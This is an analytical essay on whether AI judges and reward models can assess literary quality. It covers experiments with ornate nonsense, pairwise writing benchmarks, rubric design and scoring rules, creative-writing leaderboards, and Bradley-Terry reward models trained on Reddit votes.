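If different models share a taste, something in the text must appeal to all of them, perhaps ornament, dense imagery, abstract vocabulary, length or polish. All of these can appear in bad writing as easily as in good. Researchers have tested this by making a text more ornate and checking whether its grade changes. They have also removed the obvious faults from pairs of texts to see whether a judge can still pick the better one.

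### From a rainy street to "existential void"

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, began with a plain scene: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then altered it many times, adding words to do with the body, film noir or technology, until almost no meaning remained. One of the most extreme versions has an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". (The eschaton is the end of the world.)

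*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP article in The Star, reports that OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently gave the nonsense versions higher scores out of 10 for literary quality. They did so even with their reasoning features turned on.

The original scene is flat and could fairly get a low grade, but readers can tell what happens in it, which they can't do with the last version. Asking the models to rate "literary quality" may have encouraged them to look for literary-sounding words, though a human editor given the same request would still expect the words to mean something.

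AFP says the research has not yet been peer-reviewed. Its article gives no scores, so we don't know how much higher the models rated the nonsense. Heilig tested only OpenAI's models. His most extreme phrases mix religious, philosophical and technical words, so it isn't clear which kind raised the scores most.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them, though the phrases may also have entered its training text. Either way, recognising particular phrases doesn't mean the model has learned to detect nonsense.

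AI judges may rate ornate nonsense highly because it looks deliberate. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had a DeepSeek model sort 30 texts into six levels of quality, from classic literature to anonymous forum posts. The model averaged 79.3% accuracy over five runs, and in its written reasoning, it consistently valued intention above correctness. A judge with that priority could mistake Heilig's broken sentences for craft because they resemble experimental poetry, whereas a forum post full of mistakes looks careless. The models tested by Haverals and Martin praised a feature when the text was labelled as human and criticised it when the label said AI, so what looks deliberate also depends on the supposed author.

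Moëll's result also shows that a model can recognise very large differences in quality, although it had probably met the classic texts in training.

### Are people fooled in the same way?

Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and took no part in Heilig's work, told AFP that such text can short-circuit a model's judgment, but he wasn't sure that people are very different.

Some critics would agree with him. *The Easy Promise of Hidden Revelations*, an opinion essay about AI prose, recalls B. R. Myers's 2001 attack in *The Atlantic* on several admired American novelists. Myers argued that their showy sentences work only on a reader in a hurry: "Slow down, and things fall apart." The essay adds that literary prizes favour ornate, slightly surreal metaphors, which language models have learned to reproduce.

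Ordinary readers may make a different mistake. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* ("People prefer AI stories") describes experiments in which about 2,500 adults rated short stories by human authors and by ChatGPT writing in the same style. Almost all rated ChatGPT's higher. The researchers suggested that AI stories are usually clearer and less complex, and that many readers now prefer this. Readers who value clarity would probably dislike Heilig's nonsense.

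AFP mentions no human ratings of Heilig's texts, so Shevlin's comparison remains untested. But a person who distrusts a showy sentence can reread it slowly. A model's nearest equivalent is its reasoning feature, which didn't help the GPT models.

### Choosing between two clean texts

Many drafts contain no nonsense or obvious mistakes, so a judge has to recognise quality itself. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones in 51 categories, from fairy tales and poems to slogans and product manuals. Twenty models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the texts, so a general preference for machine writing can't explain a wrong choice.

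An automatic filter first discarded about 15% of the texts, which had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt. Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then graded texts from 0 to 3. A 2 was competent but predictable, and a 3 was creative and good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the grades differed by at least a point, and the texts didn't differ greatly in length.

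The paper calls the annotators experts. They came from a professional annotation service, passed a test in critiquing creative texts and completed eight hours of training, but they didn't have to be professional writers or editors.

Fourteen AI judges picked the annotators' choice in 53.9% of pairs on average. A judge guessing on all 1,200 English pairs would almost always score between 47% and 53%, so some of the judges had real skill. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.7% and Doubao 1.5 Pro reached 68.7%. Both models had written some of the texts, and Doubao belongs to ByteDance, where several of the researchers work. OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. It had done better when choosing between texts by acclaimed authors and AI imitations, but here both texts were written by AI, as they are in best-of-N selection.

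AI judges were no more accurate when the gap in quality was wider. The median grades in English were 3 for the preferred texts and 2 for the rejected ones, and in Chinese they were 3 and 1. On average, the judges picked the preferred text about 55% of the time in English and 52% in Chinese.

Results also varied greatly by genre. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on poetry and 34.8% on scripts, while o3 scored 72.0% and 21.7%. The table averages the fourteen judges' published scores in four of the eight genres.

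| Kind of writing | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 53% | 66% |
| Poetry | 65% | 56% |
| Scripts | 32% | 62% |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 38% |

A judge that picks the right text from a pair only a third of the time can tell the two apart but prefers the wrong one. Thirteen of the fourteen judges scored below 50% on English scripts, but there seem to be only 23 pairs of scripts, since nearly every score is a multiple of 1/23. The result for Chinese promotional writing is more convincing because all fourteen judges scored below 50% on what appear to be 118 pairs.

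Ying and colleagues suspect that the judges rely on superficial markers of each genre, but they didn't measure which ones. Their grading guide includes two faults that could be among them. A text got a 1 if it followed a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph, which a judge could easily mistake for good organisation. It also got a 1 if it used technical words out of place, such as "quantum" outside science, which could easily pass for a rich vocabulary. Heilig's nonsense also misuses technical words, such as "cryptographic hash".

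Length may also have influenced the judges, because the researchers matched it only loosely within each pair. The lengths of the preferred English texts had a standard deviation three times that of the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the two texts in every pair were almost equally long. Chen and colleagues list length bias among the recurring faults found in earlier tests of AI judges. A longer story may simply take more time to reach the same ending, even though extra length may add information to a factual answer.

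### Does reasoning help?

Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the fourteen judges' reasoning ability and their accuracy. Claude 4 Opus with reasoning scored 61.0% on the English pairs, lower than Doubao 1.5 Pro without reasoning.

The researchers also tested seven reward models, which averaged 58.2%. Four were scalar reward models, which read a text and output a single number. The other three were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

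| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

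The paper's summary reports 81.8% accuracy for generative reward models, but only one of them reached it, and only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%. The best scalar model matched the larger of those two models in English, but not in Chinese. Two of the scalar models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, although they come from different developers and one is almost four times the size of the other. The matching scores are probably a copying error, so the scalar average of 52.7% is uncertain.

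Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style requires explicit reasoning. Their results make that doubtful, because reasoning didn't help the general-purpose models that used it. The success of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B may be due more to its training or to the model its developers started from.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

Chen and colleagues later tried newer models on a sample of these texts as part of LongJudgeBench, their test of judges on long documents. The sample has 526 texts in 263 pairs, and each model judged every pair in both orders. The table shows pairwise accuracy for six models, one of them tested both with and without reasoning. The second column shows accuracy when the judge also received written criteria.

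| Judge | Plain instructions | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% |

With so few pairs, a score can easily shift by three points through chance, so the order in the middle of the table means little. But general ability clearly didn't guarantee good judgment. Qwen3-Max, for example, scored no higher than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Reasoning added about two points to Qwen3-32B's score, which could be chance. Written criteria helped only GPT-5.2.

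### New phrases and phrases that make sense

Heilig's nonsense is original, but psychologists usually require a creative idea to be appropriate as well as new. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied that definition to single phrases.

Twenty-six professional writers studied 100 passages of about 400 words. Half came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the rest from summaries of those passages. For each highlighted phrase, the writers recorded whether it made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was original. A phrase counted as creative only if it passed all three tests.

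One human author wrote, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." Its word sequences are common, but a writer found the line vivid and thought it hinted at what was to come. In a smaller follow-up with newer models, GPT-5 described someone who "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". That phrase is almost certainly rare, but a writer judged that it didn't fit the passage.

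Saakyan and colleagues measured how unusual each phrase was by checking its word sequences against the trillions of words used to train the OLMo models. Rarer phrases were more likely to be creative, but about 91% of the rarest quarter still failed at least one of the three tests.

In the OLMo passages, phrases with rarer wording were less likely to make sense in context, while in the human passages rarity made no detectable difference. A judge that rewards unusual wording will therefore make more mistakes on text like OLMo's than on human writing. The results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 were similar to OLMo's, but with five passages from each model, they could be chance.

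Saakyan and colleagues then asked models to find the phrases the writers had marked. They scored the answers with F1, which is 100 only if a model finds every marked phrase and adds no others. The writers didn't always agree, so no model could be expected to reach 100.

| Phrases to find | GPT-5 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.3 | 9.6 |
| Out of place in context | 13.5 | 2.3 |

GPT-5 did much better than chance on both tasks, so it had some ability to tell whether writing made sense. But if it had marked as many out-of-place phrases as the writers did, a score of 13.5 would mean it found only about one in seven of the ones they marked. The other leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, did about as well as GPT-5.

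A final test used GPT-5's findings to predict which passages expert readers would prefer. Each pair had one passage by a trained writer and one by a model, both imitating the same famous author, and three experts had chosen between the two passages. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found a higher density of original phrases. The odds ratio was 1.88, which means that one step up on the study's scale turns an even choice into a preference of about 65%. The number of phrases that GPT-5 considered out of place didn't predict the experts' choices.

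The novelty result is encouraging, but a person wrote one passage in every pair. Human passages contained more creative phrases, so GPT-5's count may have worked partly by identifying the human passage. Choosing between two AI drafts could be harder. The closest evidence comes from votes on LMArena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. There the odds ratio for originality was only 1.24, just short of statistical significance.

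In those votes, however, passages won less often when GPT-5 counted more out-of-place phrases in them. Its judgments of what fits a passage seem closer to the public's than to those of expert writers, who may accept a strange line because they understand its purpose.

### How weak work gets through

A judge that rewards style makes a different error from one that fails to check meaning, and each accepts a different kind of weak work. Suppose an editor receives three drafts about a man scattering his father's ashes. In the first, the prose is smooth, the clouds part, and the man forgives his father. The second is full of lines such as "the ash conjugated the grammar of the tide". The third is written plainly, and in it the man realises he has parked in a disabled bay and hurries through the ceremony.

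A judge that rewards polish would favor the first draft. The draft's weakness is that the reader has seen it all before, and checking whether each sentence makes sense wouldn't reveal that. WritingPreferenceBench has many pairs like this, in which both texts are competent but only one is surprising. A judge that looks mainly for competence has little basis for choosing between them and may fall back on length or layout.

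The second draft succeeds only if the judge makes both errors, giving credit for the unusual verb and failing to ask how ash could conjugate anything. Heilig's results suggest that GPT models can make both errors at once, and GPT-5's low score on out-of-place phrases suggests that the second is common even in ordinary fiction. An editor can test such a line by restating it in plain words to see whether the image means anything.

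The third draft might be the best, but it has few of the features these judges seem to reward. A judge that makes either error could rank it last, and an editor who read only the top-ranked draft would never see it.

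## Can a rubric catch poor writing?

AI judges favour ornate writing, so an editor can tell them to check what each image means. A rubric lists such instructions as questions, so that every text is judged on the same ones and its writer can see which it failed. Whether a rubric catches poor writing depends partly on the questions and partly on how the answers determine the verdict.

### Building a rubric

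Most rubrics start with a set of dimensions, the separate qualities the judge grades. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes a fiction rubric by Vaezi and Rezaei with nine dimensions: narrative voice, characterisation, story, setting, mood, language, dialogue, plot and image. Vaezi and Rezaei had creative writing professors review the rubric, which was a useful check because creativity means different things in different fields. *CreBench* (2025), for instance, grades a creative product on its effectiveness, aesthetics, novelty, manufacturability and systemic complexity. Those criteria may suit a chair, but they don't cover the narrator of a short story.

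Criteria can also be much narrower. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes a test of how well models judge creative writing, in which the judge applies 36 narrow criteria. Narrow criteria are easier to apply, but a judge using a long list may count the same fault several times. A story full of clichés could lose points for originality, imagery and dialogue.

Each score then needs a description. *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), which compares AI writing with a leading novelist's, uses a scale from 0 to 3. A title gets 0 if it doesn't catch the reader's attention and 2 if it is thought-provoking and arouses curiosity. But the levels for creativity run from "not creative at all" to "very creative". These descriptions only restate the numbers, so a judge has to rely on its own taste.

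Even careful descriptions can mislead a model. *Art or Artifice?* mentions a scheme that sorts creative writing into five levels: incoherent, linear, conventional, integrated and metaphoric. A judge that took "metaphoric" to mean "full of metaphors" might put Heilig's nonsense in the top level.

More levels don't necessarily make grades more precise. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five-level and seven-level scales on health questions, and the five-level scale did slightly better (0.263 against 0.254). To recover small differences, it averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 gives a score of 3.4. On fiction, the same method could break some ties between whole-number grades.

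A rubric can also include sample texts, such as one scene that experts graded 3 and another that they graded 7. These show what the grades mean for this kind of writing. The samples should differ in style, or the judge may reward a scene for resembling the higher-graded one.

Some rubrics require the judge to quote a passage to support each score. A simple program can confirm that the passage exists, which rules out invented quotations but not misreadings of real ones. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) tested a related idea by having a judge record its findings on separate components before choosing between two texts. This didn't make the judge more consistent. Its verdicts on creative quality stayed the same in 80.0% of cases when the order of the texts changed, compared with 83.3% for a judge that simply chose. The test used only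 30 pairs, so the difference is one pair.

A rubric needs a separate instruction to counter generous grading. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, required judges to give the lower grade when they were unsure between two. This rule is easy to add, but it works only when the judge is unsure, so it won't correct a judge that confidently gives every story full marks.

### Grades, yes/no tests and labels

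The same criterion can take several forms. In an invented scene, two sisters, Ruth and Dana, meet in their late mother's kitchen. Dana wants to sell the house, and Ruth has refused for months. They quarrel over who gets a chipped teapot, and neither mentions the sale. Then Ruth signs the contract, and nothing in this scene or any earlier one explains why.

A judge using grades might give the scene 2 out of 10 for motivation. A reader can tell from the score that the problem is serious, but not where it is, and another judge might give the same problem a 4.

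A judge could instead answer a yes/no question, such as "Does the script give Ruth a reason to sign?" This leaves less room for disagreement, and the writer knows what to fix. But somebody has to think of the right question, and easy questions are often trivial. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and training data, gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon. A judge could check that it is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon, but a dreadful poem could pass all three tests. Harder questions again require judgment, and the AI judges that applied the Torrance tests failed at that.

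A judge can assign labels and leave the arithmetic to a program, as in DramaBench. The judge could mark each decision a character makes as "prepared" or "unprepared", and the program could calculate the percentage that were prepared. If the sisters make six decisions and only Ruth's signature is unprepared, the scene scores 83%. That score is misleading even though the label is right, because the formula gives Ruth's decision to sign, on which the scene depends, the same weight as the decision to put the kettle on.

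The judge may also receive the rubric whole or split into its criteria. RAND, a research organisation, compares five grading methods, which include both options. Splitting the rubric costs more, but it can stop a good impression of the dialogue from raising the other grades. However, it didn't prevent uniform grades in Tutone and colleagues' study.

### When one score is a 2

Suppose the judge grades the kitchen scene on five dimensions, and a script needs an average of 7 to pass.

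| Dimension | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | 9 |
| Subtext | 9 |
| Setting | 8 |
| Pace | 8 |
| Motivation | 2 |
| **Average** | **7.2** |

The scene passes, although its main event makes no sense. It would pass with any motivation score, because the other four scores add up to 34. Even a 1, the lowest score on the 10-point scale, would leave the average at exactly 7.

Raising the weight of motivation from 20% to 25% of the total would help with this scene by lowering its average to 6.9. But the other dimensions would then count for less, so a scene with excellent motivation and dreadful dialogue would pass more easily.

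Setting a minimum score for each dimension deals with both cases. If no score may fall below 5, the kitchen scene fails because of its 2, however good the teapot quarrel is. This suits drama, where good dialogue can't make up for a decision that nobody believes.

The rule also makes the verdict depend on the judge's least reliable score. If a judge wrongly scores an acceptable dimension below 5 1 time in 20, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 23% of acceptable scenes when the rubric has five dimensions and 40% when it has ten. Adding dimensions to a rubric with a minimum therefore makes it harsher, even if each new dimension is sensible. If the judge hardly ever gives low scores, the rule would almost never apply.

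The rule most harms work that breaks a convention on purpose. In Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, two men wait for someone who never comes. A judge grading how well events advance the plot could reasonably give it a 2, and the rule would then reject one of the best-known plays of the twentieth century. Ruth's signature might be deliberate too, if the film reveals an hour later that she has already promised the house to someone else.

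Letting the judge waive the minimum when a fault looks intentional would be a risky remedy with the judges described so far, since ornate nonsense can also look intentional. It would be safer to set minimums only for faults that are rarely deliberate, such as a character in two places at once, and to have the editor read any scene that fails on another dimension. The editor would have to read more scenes, but the rubric wouldn't automatically reject *Godot*.

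### Criteria made for each task

A single rubric can't cover every story. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had a model follow three steps to build a new rubric for each writing request.

The model, Qwen3-32B, first proposes 15 to 20 dimensions and explains how a judge could observe each one. At least half must be specific to the request. It then merges overlapping dimensions, leaving 5 to 8. Finally, it writes 5 to 8 descriptions for each dimension, ranging from clear failure to full success. Each description covers two adjacent scores. For an argument, the descriptions might address whether the evidence is relevant, then whether it supports the conclusion, and then whether the writer explains the connection.

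The total is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum. Like any average, it lets high scores offset low ones. It also weights each dimension by how many levels the model happened to describe. A dimension with eight descriptions has a maximum of 16, so it counts 1.6 times as much as one with five, which has a maximum of 10.

Zhao and colleagues used the rubrics to train two small writing models. Qwen3-32B wrote five texts for each request, and the small models were trained to imitate the highest-scoring one. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the researchers used the rubric scores as rewards. The small models also received the rubric before writing.

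The researchers tested which parts helped by leaving some of them out (ablation). The table shows the results for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests. "One-step" means that Qwen3-32B wrote the whole rubric at once.

| Training | All writing | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation, no rubric in the prompt | 0.725 | 0.66 |
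| Imitation, one-step rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| Imitation, three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| One-step rubrics, plus reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Three-step rubrics, plus reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

At the imitation stage, one-step rubrics did no better than no rubric, while three-step rubrics raised the score by about 0.09. The way a developer builds a rubric evidently matters more than simply having one. In literature and art, however, reinforcement learning halved the three-step method's advantage, from 0.12 to 0.06.

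A small Qwen model trained to apply WritingBench's criteria gave all these scores. Qwen3-32B had also written the rubrics and the training examples, so a preference shared by Qwen models could have inflated the results. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the final comparison with four larger AI judges, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2, and four human experts who didn't know which model had written what. Training raised the experts' average score from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one, Qwen3-8B. Every AI judge also preferred the trained versions.

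All three AI judges with published scores by subject gave both trained models their lowest marks in literature and art. In that field, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1 also placed the smaller trained model below LongWriter-Zero, an older and larger writing model.

The experts also saw an improvement, but they had to use the same criteria and scale as the AI judges. A novelist free to object to anything might not see one.

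The experiment also doesn't test whether the rubrics catch poor writing. The writing model received each rubric along with the request, so it may have improved because it had a more detailed brief. Feedback based on the rubrics also helped models that had no extra training. When DeepSeek-V3.2 revised its drafts using criteria from a small rubric-writing model, the WritingBench judge scored the revisions 0.864, compared with 0.838 when people had written the criteria. A rubric can therefore be a good checklist for a writer even if it isn't reliable enough to use for accepting or rejecting the result.

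In those revisions, a draft passed only if it reached 90% of the possible score. This partly makes up for the weakness of averages. The kitchen scene would get 72% and go back for another draft. Even with 10s on the other four dimensions, it would get only 84%. But a solid scene with 8s on every dimension would also fail, so a pass mark that high is better for requesting revisions than for choosing what to publish.

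### Three leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank models by the quality of their writing, and they use rubrics in different ways.

Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3* describes a test in which each model answers 32 prompts three times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades each model's 96 texts against a rubric, then compares different models' texts in pairs. A rating system similar to Elo uses the results to rank the models, taking into account how clearly each text won.

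In the second test, created by Lech Mazur, each model wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words, according to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*. Each story had to include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a motivation and a tone. Seven AI judges answered 16 questions about each story on a scale from 0 to 10, and the model's score was the average.

The questions covered six general qualities, including plot and originality, and the use of each of the ten elements. If there was one question for each and all 16 counted equally, the elements made up 62.5% of the grade. A dull story that scored 4 on every general quality and 9 on every element would then get 7.1.

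Mazur later replaced the grades with comparisons between pairs of stories. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, stopped updating its page and kept the last graded table, which dates from August 2025 and covers 50 models. It explains that the new ratings are relative to the other models in the comparison, so a model's rating can change even if its stories stay the same. Epoch's index of AI progress requires scores on a fixed scale. Like any ranking, the new ratings can't show whether even the best model's stories are good.

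Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* uses human judges, including professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. The judges made more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which models wrote the texts. They also rated eight qualities, including coherence, creativity and humour, and explained their choices.

| | EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | Lech Mazur, original form | Hemingway-bench |
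|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Seven AI models | Professional and other experienced writers |
| Writing | Creative prompts | Very short stories with ten required elements | Creative, business and everyday writing |
| Published score | Relative rating | Average grade from 0 to 10 | Relative rating |

Surge describes a case where the writers and EQ-Bench's judge disagreed. The prompt asked for a story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2 Instruct's version opens by comparing time to "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". One writer counted four metaphors in the first five sentences and complained that the story ends years after college. Several writers compared this version with Gemini 3 Flash's, and all preferred Gemini's, but EQ-Bench's judge chose Kimi's.

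EQ-Bench's rubric caught the overwriting, but its other criteria outweighed this. The judge correctly favoured Gemini on "Avoids Poetic Overload" and "Avoids Verbosity". It favoured Kimi on the other seven criteria, including coherence and following instructions, which the writer considered Kimi's worst failings. Surge marks the strength of each preference with plus signs, and Kimi received 28 in total to Gemini's 3.

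Surge says that Kimi K2 Instruct, the model behind the losing story, ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time. By August 2026, it was 33rd of 35 on Hemingway-bench. The rankings cover different dates and sets of models, so comparing them exaggerates the disagreement between the benchmarks, but the gap is still large.

Surge also says that EQ-Bench's scores agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". It gives no sample size, and "as little as" suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results. Surge also chose the examples, and because it sells human evaluation, it benefits when automated grading looks bad.

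One of Surge's examples is unfair to EQ-Bench. The task was to write a text message for a distraught mother, and EQ-Bench's judge praised the losing message for its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure". Those are odd qualities to praise in a text message, but Surge had applied a creative writing rubric to a different kind of task. The example is better evidence that a criterion can suit one kind of text but not another.

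Rankings can also change because the tasks differ, even when the judges make no errors. Surge's writers found GPT-5.2 excellent at professional emails but weak at creative work, so its position on a mixed leaderboard is a poor guide to the quality of its fiction. Small differences in rank may also be meaningless. Claude Fable 5 leads Hemingway-bench with 1,118 points, ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1,075. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, Claude would win about 56% of their head-to-head comparisons.

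### Can a story succeed outside the rubric?

The kitchen scene has a fault that an average score hides. In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) are more concerned about merits that a rubric misses. They argue that a rubric's designer chooses its dimensions in advance, but a good story may succeed in a way the designer never considered. A story told entirely through a shopping list might be superb and still score badly on dialogue, setting and pace.

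They also object to adding up separate scores, because the parts of a story affect one another. A character's psychology shapes the plot, and the plot limits the tone. In a weighted sum, an extra point for dialogue counts the same whether or not the character has any reason to speak. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026), an earlier paper by Zou and Xu, proposes judging each choice in its full context first and using dimensions afterwards to explain the verdict.

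A minimum score partly answers the second objection, because a low score on one dimension can then override high scores on the others. It doesn't answer the first objection, and it makes that problem worse if the shopping-list story scores below 5 for dialogue.

Their own experiment gives little support to either objection. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 100 records of experts explaining creative decisions. On 20 literary examples, the fine-tuned model's word probabilities responded more strongly to what the author, the audience and the real world required. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and no people graded anything. The experiment can't show that the model judges fiction better than a model using a rubric.

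Spangher and colleagues provide better evidence, but it supports only the first objection. Their criteria predicted readers' votes less well than a trained model did, so they checked whether the problem was how they combined the criteria. They tried several more flexible methods, including some that let criteria affect one another. The predictions didn't improve, which means something was missing from the criteria themselves. Interactions between criteria could still matter for a rare disaster like Ruth's signature, which would hardly affect an average over thousands of stories.

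Two annotators then looked for what the criteria had missed. For each task, which could be in fiction or one of several other fields, they read 50 texts that the trained model rated much higher than the rubric did. In 62% of the texts, they found a quality in the text itself, most often clear writing or a twist. In 22%, the quality depended on comparison with other work, usually because the idea or style was new. The annotators could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. A designer can easily add "has a good twist" to a rubric, but it is much harder to tell a judge how to recognise one.

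The choice of dimensions can also favour AI writing when people do the grading. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three human readers used a Korean writing rubric to grade six essays by students and six by each of four models. Every reader gave every model a higher average than the students, by 9 to 31 points. The AI essays may have been better, and the sample is tiny. But the readers agreed less about the two creativity criteria, which are the closest to literary merit, than about the total, so the creativity scores are less dependable.

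### Finding faults or ranking excellence

Defenders of rubrics can reply that an editor doesn't need a rubric to recognise a masterpiece. It may be enough for the rubric to find the faults in a bad draft, because faults are more alike than merits. *QUIET* (2026) criticises rubrics on the same grounds as Zou and Xu but accepts that rubrics work well at scale for highly standardised tasks.

Some evidence supports this division of labour. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, people and an AI judge compared the same 30 pairs of texts on two questions.

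| Question | Same choice as people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which text follows the instructions better? | 63.3% | 0.544 |
| Which is better creative writing? | 40.0% | 0.078 |

The people could also call a pair a tie, so 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but the kappa shows almost no agreement. Agreement on instructions was moderate. Only one person judged each pair, so the second result may partly reflect that person's taste. A story can also include everything the prompt asked for and still be lifeless, so ignoring an instruction isn't the same as writing badly.

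The same division could explain why written criteria helped so little on Chen and colleagues' pairs of competent texts, which had few obvious faults for the judges to find.

*R2-Write* (2026) reports much higher agreement. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 graded 50 pieces of creative writing with rubrics, and three experts accepted the scores and main reasons about 89% of the time. But the experts saw each verdict before deciding whether they agreed, and a reader who would have given a piece a 5 could easily accept a 7 that came with a sensible explanation. The figure would be much better evidence of whether the judges could spot weak work if the experts had graded the texts first.

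Some faults are also harder to find than others. DramaBench's labels were more reliable for contradictions than for out-of-character lines. A judge can check a contradiction by comparing two passages, but to see that a line is wrong for a character, or that a metaphor is empty, it needs much of the same taste it would need to recognise a good line or metaphor.

The defence therefore holds for missing elements, contradictions and broken formats, but much less well for clichés or unearned endings. Rubrics may also capture excellence better than the defence assumes, as the results for editors' best-of lists suggested. A stricter test would mix stories that editors had rejected for their writing with some they had accepted, and count how many of the rejected ones a judge using its rubric also rejected.

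## Can a judge be trained on human preferences?

A rubric includes only the qualities its designer thought of and could describe. A developer can instead train a model on thousands of pairs of stories, each marked to show which story people preferred, so that it learns the pattern in their choices. The resulting judge is called a reward model. Its judgments depend on whose preferences it learned and what kind of writing they were about.

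### From choices to scores

Many reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each story a score, r, and the formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer story A to story B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher, 88% if A scores 2 points higher, and 95% if A scores 3 points higher.

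Fein and colleagues built this kind of judge by taking a language model and adding a layer that turns its internal representation of a story into a single score. Training adjusts the whole model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of error. The loss for a pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice people made. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 if the preferred story scored 1 point higher, 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 1.31 if the preferred story scored 1 point lower. A confident mistake therefore causes a large correction, and a pair the model already gets right by a wide margin has almost no effect.

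Because every story has one score, the judge avoids the circular preferences that can arise in pairwise comparisons.

But the formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural pass mark. Two stories with scores of −3 and −2 give the same 73% prediction as two with scores of 7 and 8, and adding 10 to every score would change neither the predictions nor the loss.

Fein and colleagues trained their judge on which story received more votes, so 73% is its estimate of the chance that A won the vote, not the share of readers who would prefer A.

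### Learning from Reddit votes

The LitBench stories come from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users have posted more than a million stories in reply to one another's prompts. Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality because a story posted early has longer to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore used a pair of stories only if the one with more votes was posted later. Both stories needed at least 10 votes, and the vote counts had to differ by at least 25%.

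The researchers also dropped stories of fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens. In the remaining pairs, the longer story had won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 later pairs for testing. The test stories average 550 words.

The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small Llama model trained on 395,000 pairs selected without accounting for posting time never exceeded about 65% accuracy on the test pairs. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs selected to account for posting time but not length, levelled off at 70% and usually chose the longer story.

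The table compares the main judges on the test pairs.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Trained generative judge, with copied reasoning | 72% |
| Trained generative judge, verdict only | 78% |
| Trained Bradley-Terry judge (Llama 8B) | 78% |

The two best trained judges beat the best untrained one by 5 points, a gap too large to be chance with 2,480 pairs. Both were small models, so training on the right preferences evidently mattered more than size.

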